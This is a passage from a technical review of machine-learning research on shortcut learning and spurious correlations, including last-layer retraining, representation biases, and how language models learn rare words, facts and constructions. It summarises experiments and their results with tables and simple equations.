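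Pretraining on other images doesn't remove the problem either. Lim and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and its predictions on the test images matched the shortcut labels more often than the true labels. That isn't surprising, because they chose the shortcut labels after inspecting the network's predictions. But the shortcut labels were also more closely aligned with the kernel's strongest eigenfunctions than the true labels were, as the theory predicts.

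CLIP, a widely used model trained to match images with captions, also shows signs of the same preference. Fazla and Hashemi give examples of Waterbirds image pairs that CLIP represents as very similar because they share a background, even though the birds look different. These examples were selected, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. They also involve CLIP's representations rather than a classifier's predictions, and a classifier built on CLIP might still rely on the bird.

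The text result in the table comes from a transformer trained only on the benchmark's comments, so it is weak evidence about large language models, which first learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. That training has far more targets than a single label, but it isn't clear how much the extra targets keep a model from settling for surface features.

### Training on more than the label

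The generative classifiers in the table are the closest test of whether extra targets help. A standard classifier learns the probability of each label given the input, while a generative classifier learns to model the whole input given a label. To classify a new image or comment, it tries every label and picks the one that makes the input most probable.

For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. For text, they trained a language model on comments that began with a marker for the correct label. A network that has to model a waterbird on land needs to account for the bird as well as the background, because modeling the background correctly does not reduce its error on the bird.

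The generative classifiers did better on the hard test in all five benchmarks. After testing several explanations, the researchers concluded that modelling the whole input gives a more consistent learning signal. This fits the prediction that additional targets reduce dependence on shortcuts.

But the two kinds of classifier also had different architectures. For images, the standard classifiers were ResNets and the generative ones were diffusion models that used the U-Net design. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers did better on both the ordinary and hard tests, and their hard-test accuracy was about what their ordinary accuracy would predict. On CelebA and CivilComments, their hard-test accuracy was higher than their ordinary accuracy would predict, which is stronger evidence of a specific advantage against shortcuts.

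More detailed labels might also help. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) gives the example of a network learning to tell cats from dogs. With only those two labels, it can reach low error by learning common features, such as the shape of the ears. If each subclass has its own label, the network also has to learn the rarer features that distinguish the subclasses. It can then use those features to classify a photograph where the ears are hard to see.

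*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) reports that adding explanations to training helped agents that learn from rewards on difficult tasks. In one setting, where agents had to learn to experiment, those without explanations about rewards learned nothing on the hard levels. But an explanation can point directly to the relevant feature, so its benefit may have little to do with the number of targets.

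A cleaner test would keep the architecture and images the same and change only the outputs. One network would predict "waterbird" or "landbird", and others would also predict properties such as webbed feet and bill shape. If coherence among the targets matters, properties that vary with the type of bird should reduce reliance on the background more than an equal number of unrelated properties. The unrelated properties serve as a control, because any extra target could force the network to look at the bird.

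### When the easy feature is the right one

An easy feature that predicts the label is often worth using. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that gradient starvation can help when the dominant feature in training is also reliable in later use, because it prevents the network from learning weaker features that could lead to overfitting.

The CivilComments results support this reply. The standard classifier was right on 90.6% of the ordinary test and the generative classifier on 79.8%, so someone who expected future comments to resemble the training data might reasonably prefer the standard one. But on three of the image benchmarks, the generative classifier was more accurate on both tests, so avoiding shortcuts doesn't always reduce accuracy on the ordinary test.

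The best classifier may also make some use of a shortcut, but the networks that Hermann and colleagues trained relied on shortcuts more than it would. In one Waterbirds experiment, the type of bird had a predictivity of 0.99, and the researchers varied how well the background predicted the label. ResNet-18's accuracy depended on the background far more than the best classifier's did, so the best classifier's use of the background can justify only part of the network's.

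How much the excess matters depends on where people use the classifier. A classifier that recognises cats only by their fur will find 99% of them if hairless cats are as rare as they were in training, but only half if hairless cats are as common as furry ones. If the training photographs had included no hairless cats, fur and shape would have fitted the labels equally well, so choosing fur wouldn't have been a statistical mistake.

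## Does a network that relies on a surface feature still learn the core feature?

A network that relies on a surface feature often still learns the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a classifier on Waterbirds photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its accuracy on the worst group of ordinary test images was 38.4%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same classifier reached 94% on its worst group without further training. It had learned to recognise the birds, but the backgrounds had more influence on its predictions.

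In other experiments, the network learned very little about the core feature. Fixing such a network requires training it to learn a new representation, whereas a network that already represents the core feature only needs to give it more weight.

### Two tests of what a network has learned

A classifier's last layer computes a weighted sum of the activities h₁, h₂, … in the layer before it:

f(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + …

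A network may ignore a bird's shape either because its activities carry no information about shape or because its weights give that information too little influence. Researchers test which explanation is right by freezing the activities and fitting new weights.

Whereas a probe is trained to predict any chosen feature, last-layer retraining fits new last-layer weights to predict the original label, using a small, balanced set of images in which the shortcut and the label are unrelated. The background doesn't help predict the label in these images, so the new layer has to use other information in the network's activities. Its accuracy on the minority groups indicates how well the network represents the core feature.

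Probes need balanced images too, because they can detect something merely correlated with their target, such as fur instead of a cat's shape. *ICON Decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) points out a similar weakness in methods that check networks for shortcuts by testing which concepts can be decoded from them.

Both tests measure whether a feature can be decoded, so a high score doesn't show that the original network relied on the feature or learned it during training. A low score may mean that the information is missing, that it is present in a form a linear layer can't read, or that there were too few balanced images to fit the weights.

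### Features that fade during training

Hermann and Lampinen used probes to study what networks learn when two features predict the label equally well. They trained networks from random weights on their images of coloured, textured shapes, but made two of the features match perfectly. For example, every triangle might be red.

One feature always became much easier to decode than the other. AlexNet favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as in the untrained network. When colour and shape matched, shape became harder to decode than before training in two of the three layers tested, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

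Hermann and Lampinen also let one feature determine the label and varied how often a second feature agreed with it. Training generally left the second feature as easy to decode as before, or made it harder to decode, and how often the two agreed made little difference until the rate was very high. At 90% agreement, the second feature became slightly easier to decode.

In another experiment, the input was 32 binary numbers. Half of them carried a feature that a linear layer could extract, and the other half carried a harder one based on "exclusive or". The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the hard one. Probes could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Probes could still recover individual input numbers with about 80% accuracy, so the network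 had kept much of the input information without combining it into the hard feature.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion using standard benchmarks. They trained networks normally, then discarded the last layer and fitted a new one to held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. They repeated the fit ten times with different balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

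The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. It includes group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce its error on whichever group it does worst on. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences are related, and the shortcut is to rely on negation words, which often accompany contradictions.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | After retraining the last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
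| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

A single linear layer can't construct a complicated feature that is missing from its input. The large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA therefore suggest that these networks already represented the birds and the hair colour well.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) then asked whether group DRO improves the representation or only the last layer's weights. In their Waterbirds experiments, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% after ordinary training and 90.6% after group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of each network, it was 91.1% for the ordinarily trained network and 90.0% for the group DRO network. Across all their datasets, no specialised method kept an advantage of more than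 one or two percentage points after retraining. These methods had mostly improved how the last layer weights features that ordinary training also produces.

However, the last layer isn't always the main problem. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested it on images whose shape suggested one object and texture another. It classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%, so retraining the last layer produced only about a fifth of that increase.

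### Where did the core feature come from?

The Waterbirds networks were also pretrained on ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to balanced Waterbirds data. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% when they had also trained the rest of the network on Waterbirds. With a stronger pretrained network, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. That network's pretraining data had labelled classes for many of the same types of bird.

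The classifier with the grey backgrounds may have learned most of its information about birds from ImageNet, and its training on perfectly matched backgrounds didn't erase that information. When Izmailov and colleagues started from random weights instead, the retrained networks did poorly on Waterbirds and on the satellite images of FMOW. Starting from random weights was much less of a disadvantage on CelebA.

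To study networks without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used images made of two halves. The top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the shortcut, and the bottom half defined the label. In different versions, the bottom half showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

When the halves always matched in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new linear layer could still recover the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart. When 1% of the training images had mismatched halves, the new layer did almost as well as a network trained with the top half blacked out, in all three versions. A few counterexamples therefore greatly improved the representation when the core feature was complex.

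*Complexity Matters* found a similar threshold with artificial rules. As the shortcut became more reliable, the time a network needed to learn the core feature hardly changed up to a point, then rose sharply. Even when the shortcut agreed with the label in 99% of examples, a network given an endless supply of fresh examples eventually learned the core feature perfectly. With limited data, networks that learned the core feature more slowly also performed worse in the end.

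Longer training therefore helps a network that still has to learn the core feature and continues to receive new counterexamples. It made little difference to the pretrained networks that Izmailov and colleagues studied, because they already represented much of the feature when this training began. In some of their runs with group DRO and similar methods, worst-group accuracy fell late in training, but retraining the last layer restored it. These networks had kept the core feature but given more weight to the shortcut.

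These conditions help explain why the optimistic results differ from Hermann and Lampinen's. Their networks had no pretraining, and the image experiment where a useful feature faded had no counterexamples. In the experiment with binary numbers, the harder feature was itself wrong 10% of the time, and the network had only 256 training examples. The disagreement is mostly about which situation is typical of real problems, and that depends on the problem.

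### Later tests on medical images

Medical images are a demanding test of last-layer retraining because they look unlike ImageNet photographs and balanced examples are expensive to collect. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that the method could improve worst-group accuracy on medical data but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

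Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues reported how the result depends on the number of balanced images in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a conference in April 2026. They used ISIC, a set of photographs of skin tumours in which half of the benign cases but only 0.5% of the malignant ones include a coloured bandage. The worst group is malignant tumours with bandages, which a network may misjudge as benign.

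A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on ISIC scored 33.5% on this group. Retraining its last layer with 25 images from each of the four groups lowered the score to 20.6%. The score was 30.3% with 50 images per group, 58.4% with 100, and 73.0% with 200. The representation was frozen throughout, so the low scores reflect the shortage of images for fitting the last layer. Someone who ran the test with only 25 images per group might have wrongly concluded that the network had learned nothing useful about tumours.

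The results for AlexNet on Waterbirds were different. Retraining its last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 20.2% to 56–58%, and going from 25 to 200 images per group hardly helped. Ordinary training on a balanced subset reached 72.1% with the largest number of images. This could mean AlexNet represented the birds poorly, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that last-layer retraining assumes a network has learned both features, and that this assumption still has no theoretical justification. Their theorem describes an extreme case in which the assumption fails because the minority group becomes vanishingly small.

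### Which units carry the shortcut?

In a network with 100 hidden units, *Complexity Matters* found that some units carried the shortcut and others carried the core feature. The shortcut units had their largest weights on the shortcut's inputs throughout training, while the others gradually developed large weights on the core feature's inputs. The shortcut units remained after the network had learned the core feature, and their outgoing weights stayed fairly stable. This separation makes it easy to explain last-layer retraining, which worked mainly by reducing the shortcut units' outgoing weights.

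Larger networks separate core and spurious features less cleanly. Ahsan and colleagues start from earlier evidence that single units often carry both, so switching off a unit to remove the shortcut would also damage the core feature. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) introduced a score for how much each unit depends on spurious features, so researchers don't have to assume a clean division.

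Mixed units don't necessarily prevent a linear layer from separating the features. Suppose that c is the core feature, s is the shortcut, and two units have activities

h₁ = c + s and h₂ = c − s

Both units contain the shortcut, but it cancels when they are added, leaving 2c. A new last layer can learn this sum if it is trained on enough balanced examples. Switching off either unit would leave the other, which still mixes both features.

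Ahsan and colleagues looked for such combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce another network's activity through a larger set of units, only a few of which are meant to be active at a time. They identified the new units that were most active when the shortcut was present, set the top 1% to zero, and converted the rest back into the original network's activity. The original last layer, with its weights unchanged, then classified the result.

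On ISIC, this raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.9% with only 25 labelled images per group. The result is stronger evidence about the original classifier than a retrained layer can provide, because the original weights could already use the network's tumour features once the bandage signal was gone. The bird classifier could similarly use bird features once the background was grey.

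The method worked less well for AlexNet on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy reached only 41% to 51%, possibly because the shortcut was harder to isolate. Ahsan and colleagues note that their most consistent results came from the network in which particular units clearly carried the shortcut.

### Equally useful features can take up unequal space

A network that represents two features and uses both without error can still devote far more of its activity to one of them.

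*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* tested networks with a separate output for each feature, so the features didn't have to compete to predict one label. In the simplest case, the easy feature was the value of one input number, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The trained network predicted both perfectly on new data.

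The easy feature predicted far more of the variation in the network's activity than the hard one did. This share kept growing long after the network had mastered the easy feature, especially while it was learning the hard one.

The order of learning explained part of the gap, which narrowed but didn't close when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first. The rest seemed to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in different ways, which can spread the feature's activity over several intermediate patterns. The gap vanished when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted all the activity related to that feature's inputs.

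Frequency also had an effect. A feature present in 10% of the examples accounted for less of the variation in the network's activity than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the network output both perfectly. The researchers suggest that common features effectively receive more weight updates and so are learned earlier. But some of the difference comes from how variance is calculated. A yes-or-no feature present in a fraction p of the examples has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one. Even if both shifted the network's activity by the same amount, the rare feature would account for only 36% as much variation.

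The bias doesn't always favour the easy feature. Colour dominated the activity of plain convolutional networks that classified the colour, texture and shape of single objects. Shape dominated in ResNets given the same task, although they too had learned colour first. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, could also produce a slight bias towards the hard feature with some training methods. *Representation biases* cites evidence of similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

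### What a similarity plot can hide

A feature that accounts for a small share of the activity can be invisible in a plot of which items have similar patterns. In an invented example, an easy feature moves an item's pattern to +3 or −3 along one direction, and a hard feature moves it to +1 or −1 along another. If the features are independent and each value is equally common, the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance and the hard one for 10%. The squared distance between two items is 36 if they differ only in the easy feature and 4 if they differ only in the hard one, so a tree diagram will group the items by the easy feature. The output layer can still recover both features without error by giving the hard one a weight three times as large.

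*Learned feature representations* found the same thing in trained networks. The network's activity, plotted along the two directions in which it varied most, formed two clean clusters defined entirely by the easy feature. When the researchers kept only those two directions, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one.

Comparing whole networks can be just as misleading. Two networks that each computed a pair of odd-or-even features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features. Yet the hard feature's small share of the activity still affected the network's answers. By pushing the activity along the direction associated with that feature, the researchers could reverse the network's answers about it without changing its answers about the easy one. Reversing answers about the hard feature took smaller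 pushes than reversing answers about the easy one.

Similarity plots are more useful for predicting how a network will generalise. The researchers froze some of their networks and trained new classifiers on the networks' activity, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were strongly predictive, the new classifiers relied much more on the easy one. The features that dominated the frozen representation therefore influenced what the classifiers learned, even though the networks had already learned both features.

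In the Rumelhart network, the diagrams may therefore lag behind the learning. When the canary moves from the daisy's group to the robin's, the network may have learned about the canary's wings some time earlier, but the wings may only now account for enough of its activity to change the grouping. To find out when the network learned about the wings, a researcher would have to check which properties it outputs for "canary has", or train a probe, at each stage.

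## How rare can a property be and still be learned?

Whether a network learns a rare property depends on how much related cases help and on whether an easier feature already gives the right answer most of the time, so there is no single level of rarity below which learning fails. A language model can learn something about an English construction that never appears in its training text. But a classifier can keep relying on a surface feature even when one in ten of the relevant training examples contradicts it.

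### Why rare words are slow to learn

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each token in the vocabulary is a separate class, as "cat" and "dog" are for an image classifier. By Zipf's law, the kth most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, so the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. But rare words are so numerous that together they make up a large part of any text.

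In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. They sorted the tokens by frequency and divided them into groups that each made up about 10% of the text. With plain gradient descent, the model made little or no progress on the rarest tokens. With Adam, a training method that divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, the model made progress on every group.

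To check that rarity was the cause, the researchers created a similar imbalance in images. They took a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images per digit and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each. They made each new class by copying existing images and putting a barcode in the corner. The new classes made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on them, while Adam improved on both halves. On ImageNet photographs, the two methods performed about equally well when the classes were equally common, but a gap appeared when the class frequencies followed Zipf's law.

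A simplified model explains the difference. Suppose each class k has its own weight, w_k is that weight's distance from its correct value, and π_k is the class's frequency. Each step of gradient descent, with step size α, changes the distance to

(1 − απ_k) w_k

If a common word makes up 10% of the text, a step size of 10 corrects its weight in one step. For a word that makes up 0.01%, each step at the same step size removes a thousandth of the remaining distance to the correct weight, so halving that distance takes about 690 steps. A much larger step size would correct the rare word's weight faster but make the common word's weight overshoot.

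Kunstner and colleagues compare this with sign descent, a simplified form of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the error, so the frequency π_k doesn't affect the step size. For a slightly more realistic classifier, they proved that the error on class k after time t is proportional to 1/(π_k t) under gradient descent with very small steps. A class a thousand times rarer therefore takes a thousand times as long to reach the same error. Under sign descent, the error falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency.

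The gap between rare and common classes remained when the researchers used all the data at every step, so it wasn't caused by small random batches, which can leave out rare classes. But if every training example is nearly at right angles to all the others, gradient descent learns each one separately and fits rare and common classes equally fast.

These results are about rare items with their own output weights, which Adam can adjust faster. Hairless cats share the "cat" output with furry ones, so we can't assume Adam helps as much with rare counterexamples. Adam might also change how many coherent properties are needed to make up for rarity, since the earlier calculation assumed plain gradient descent.

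### Memorising a rare case

A network can reduce its error on a rare item without learning anything that applies to other items. Kunstner and colleagues mostly measured training error, but they found a similar pattern when they tested their GPT-2 model on text held out from training.

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman gave an influential argument that memorising can be useful. By his definition, a learning method memorises an example's label if it predicts the label after training on that example but would be unlikely to predict it without doing so. He argued that much real data has a long tail of rare and atypical cases, with too little data on each to predict it accurately without memorising.

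Suppose a fifth of the animals a classifier will have to label belong to breeds that each appeared once in training. Any one of those training labels could be wrong. But a classifier that ignored them all would have to guess on a fifth of its future cases, so it is more accurate if it memorizes them.

The argument explains why a good learner might memorise, but not how much each memorised example helps. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, notes that networks probably memorise all the examples in the tail, including mislabelled ones, and that many of these examples have no significant effect on any test case. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reviews proofs that accurate learning requires memorising examples that are the only ones of their kind, and says it is unclear how far these proofs apply to typical datasets.

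*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument by suggesting that a network may handle new combinations of rare cases by combining what it has memorised about each. Storing the label of one hairless cat is still different from learning to recognise cats by their shape.

### How language models learn rare facts

Knowing a fact lies between memorising an example and learning a general rule. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowing that Paris is the capital of France from remembering a particular sentence containing that fact. They trained a language model on biographies of invented people to study how it acquires such knowledge.

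Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The biographies worded these facts in different ways, and the researchers held out some wordings of each person's facts for testing, so the model couldn't do well by repeating memorised sentences. Because the attributes were chosen at random, the model also couldn't infer one from another, so every fact was idiosyncratic in this report's terms.

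The model first learned how common each answer was overall, for instance which cities were frequent birthplaces. Its performance then plateaued at the best level possible without information about individuals. It began to learn who was born where only after this plateau. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people, and with more people, each one appeared less often in training.

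During the plateau, the model was learning how to look facts up. A transformer's attention determines how much each position in a text draws on earlier positions. To predict James's birthplace, the model needed to draw on his name, but early in training it attended more to the words indicating the kind of fact. Errors about the birthplace therefore did little to change how it processed the name. Small early weights had a similar effect in Rumelhart's network.

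Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new model from scratch with attention patterns saved from another model at different stages of its training. When the patterns came from after the first model's plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, because they directed attention away from the names.

Once a model can look up facts about some people, it can use the same ability for others. The researchers therefore made some people more common than others, with frequencies that followed a power law. An exponent of 0 made everyone equally common, and an exponent of 1 gave Zipf's law. The plateau was shortest with an exponent between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people. Greater imbalance lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people.

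After the plateau, however, imbalance slowed learning, because the model took longest to learn about the rarest people. The best distribution was more uneven when there were more people or less training time. The researchers got better results by training on a subset of people first and then on everyone equally. Repeating some people's facts can thus help a model learn other people's facts, even when the facts have nothing in common.

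Adding rare facts after training is harder. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model on biographies of new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the original biographies only partly solved this.

### Learning a construction that never appears in training

The phrase "a beautiful five days" is unusual English. "A" normally goes with a singular noun, and a number normally comes before an adjective, as in "five beautiful days". Someone who had only memorised the phrase wouldn't know whether "a beautiful four days" was acceptable. A fluent speaker knows that it is, and that "a blue five pencils" isn't.

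In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested whether a model could learn this construction from related ones. They trained small transformers on about 100 million words, an amount of language a person might encounter. The text contained 2,448 examples of the construction, in about 0.02% of its utterances. For some models, they replaced every example they had found with the same amount of other text.

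They tested the models on 2,027 new examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable. For each one, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". To keep common words from giving a phrase an advantage, the researchers scored each phrase C by

(1/|C|) · log [p_m(C | preceding words) / p_u(C)]

Here |C| is the phrase's length, p_m is the probability the model gives it, and p_u is its probability based only on how common its individual words are.

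Models trained on the full text preferred the correct phrase to all four faulty ones about 70% of the time. Models trained without any known examples still did so 47% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time if the four comparisons were independent. Models based on counts of two-word or four-word sequences scored 0%.

The four comparisons probably aren't independent, so 6.25% may be too low a baseline. A more informative control replaced the real examples with ones in an ungrammatical word order, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text were right about the invented order only 37% of the time, although they had seen it often. They scored about 43% on the real construction, which they had never seen. The rest of English evidently helped the models learn the real construction more than the invented one.

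The removal might also have missed some examples. In a final check, the search found 17 of 18 hand-labelled examples. To see whether a few missed examples could explain the result, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 real examples with an invented word order. This barely changed how well the models learned either construction.

### Which related phrases helped?

The researchers then removed possible sources of help, one kind at a time, along with the construction itself.

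| What they removed or changed | Number of cases | Effect on the missing construction |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| Phrases like "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large |
| Plural amounts treated as singular more generally, as in "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large |
| Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" or "an" | 571,874 | Large |
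| A random selection of other text | 571,874 | Smaller than the large effects above |

The effect of plural amounts fits the idea that coherence can make up for rarity. "A few days", "six months is a long time" and "a beautiful five days" all treat several things as a single amount. The model could learn this property from phrases like the first two, which are common, and apply it to the third kind, which is missing from its training data.

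Some of the help in the fourth row came from a frequent surface pattern. In the original text, adjectives followed "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers did, so a model could score "a beautiful five" higher than "a five beautiful" without having learned anything about amounts. Removing this difference also affected models that only counted four-word sequences. "The usual forty dollars" hardly helped, although it has almost the same form as the missing construction.

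Removing the related phrases mattered much less when the training text included the construction itself. Misra and Mahowald also split the examples of the construction into two halves, one with more varied words and one with more repetition. Models generally learned more from the varied half, although variety in the numbers alone had little effect.

These experiments cover one English construction and test only its form. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) notes ample evidence that small models learn the form of rare constructions, but says it has been less clear whether the models' probabilities also reflect the meaning. Misra and Mahowald did find that their models gave lower probability to phrases people dislike, such as "a blue five pencils", even when the construction was missing from training.

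### Do other constructions show the same effect?

Later studies broadly support the idea that models learn from indirect evidence, with one important exception. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes work by Patil and colleagues, who removed various grammatical phenomena from an 83-million-word collection of Wikipedia text and also concluded that models learn from related sentences. But when Oba and colleagues inserted made-up words into the training text, with either direct or indirect evidence of how each word behaved, the models learned from the direct evidence but failed to generalise from the indirect evidence.

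*Under the Influence* says this result raises doubts about whether the filtering experiments show genuine generalisation. Misra and Mahowald's controls address part of this objection for their own construction. The tasks also differ, because "a beautiful five days" consists of familiar words, whereas a model has to learn everything about a made-up word from the inserted sentences. This difference might explain the conflict, but testing that would require using both methods on the same phenomenon.

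*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) looked for useful sentences without deciding in advance which constructions were related. It used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributes to a model's preference for grammatical sentences. Across 15 phenomena, most of the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences provided indirect evidence. Similar phenomena shared twice as much of this evidence as unrelated ones.

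*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that direct examples had a limited effect, which depended on the phenomenon and the kind of network. For "wanna", removing many ordinary questions increased the share of remaining questions that contained the word. The paper suggests that a rare form's share of the evidence may matter more than the total amount of related text. A caveat in the paper is that sentences classified as indirect evidence may contain important cues.

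### How many counterexamples does it take?

Counterexamples present a different problem, because the network already has a feature that predicts most of the labels. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts with an error made by BERT, an early language model. After training on MultiNLI, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. In the training data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap were labelled as implications, and the other 10% were counterexamples. Probes could also recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy.

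Lovering and colleagues proposed that the number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how much harder the core feature is to extract than the shortcut. They measured difficulty by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the correct labels using a classifier that learns along the way. A feature that the classifier learns quickly requires few bits.

They first trained a small network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the core feature was whether it contained a 1, which is about equally easy, the network made no errors after training with 0.1% counterexamples, or 200 sequences. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, its description length was about a thousand times the shortcut's, and the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the training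 set.

They next tested pretrained language models on 20 tasks that involved judging whether sentences were grammatical. Each task had 2,000 training sentences, and the share of counterexamples ranged from zero to 50%. They recorded the smallest share at which a model performed almost perfectly. The easier the core feature was relative to the shortcut, the smaller this share was, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the core feature was easier than the shortcut, models could use it without any counterexamples.

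Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature. Showing this would require making a feature easier to extract and checking whether the model then needed fewer counterexamples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found a similar bias towards features that are easier to extract in models trained with rewards.

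### More pretraining, fewer counterexamples

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examined how the number of counterexamples a model needs depends on its pretraining. The researchers pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

They then trained each model to classify sentences using labels that fitted both a linguistic feature and a surface feature. For example, every sentence with the positive label might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contain the word "the". Each test sentence had only one of the two features. The test sentences also came from different templates, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising the counterexamples.

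The table shows roughly how many counterexamples it took, out of 10,000 training sentences, for the linguistic feature to begin to win.

| Words read in pretraining | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 |
| 10 million | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Sometimes none |

These figures combine 20 pairs of features, and the results differed greatly between pairs. Most models relied on the linguistic features rather than sentence length even without counterexamples. But they relied heavily on capitalisation, and even the public RoBERTa needed ten counterexamples before it used irregular past-tense verbs instead. The models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 counterexamples.

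Most of the models, including many with little pretraining, could learn the linguistic features when no surface feature competed with them. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that models learn to represent these features early but need far more text to learn to prefer them. Lovering and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation, that further pretraining makes the linguistic features easier to extract. A model can pass a test of whether it can learn a feature even if that feature is harder for it to learn than capitalisation. Evidence that pretraining changed a model's preference without changing the features' relative description lengths would favour Warstadt and colleagues' account.

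### Does the number or the share matter?

A rate of 0.1% meant 200 counterexamples in Lovering and colleagues' number task, two in their grammar tasks, and ten in Warstadt and colleagues' experiments. In each series, the training set stayed the same size, so the number and share of counterexamples rose together. We therefore can't tell from these results whether ten counterexamples would still be enough among a million sentences.

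Some evidence suggests that the share matters. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, the network relies on the shortcut when counterexamples make up a vanishing share of the training data. The "wanna" result also suggests that share matters, although that experiment didn't involve a shortcut.

The number of examples can also matter. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested methods for finding features whose link with the label stays reliable when conditions change. On difficult artificial data, the practical methods went sharply from failure to success around a critical number of examples. An exhaustive search of the possible features did well throughout and needed up to 27 times fewer examples to reach the same accuracy. So the smaller datasets contained enough information to identify the right features, but the practical methods couldn't find them.

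Any threshold depends on the learning method and on pretraining. If a network fails with 50 counterexamples, we can't conclude that 50 are too few to reveal the rule. Some pretrained language models needed no counterexamples.

### Is there a general law?

None of these studies establishes a general law linking frequency, relatedness and learning time. Kunstner and colleagues' result comes close for unrelated items under plain gradient descent, where learning time is inversely proportional to frequency. The plateau in fact learning follows a similar pattern when every person appears equally often in the data. But Adam weakens the first relationship, and making some people appear more often changes the second.

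A law based only on an item's own frequency also can't explain the missing construction. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, a construction with a frequency of zero would take forever to learn. A better law would have to count evidence from related cases, perhaps as an effective number of examples:

n_eff = n + r₁n₁ + r₂n₂ + …

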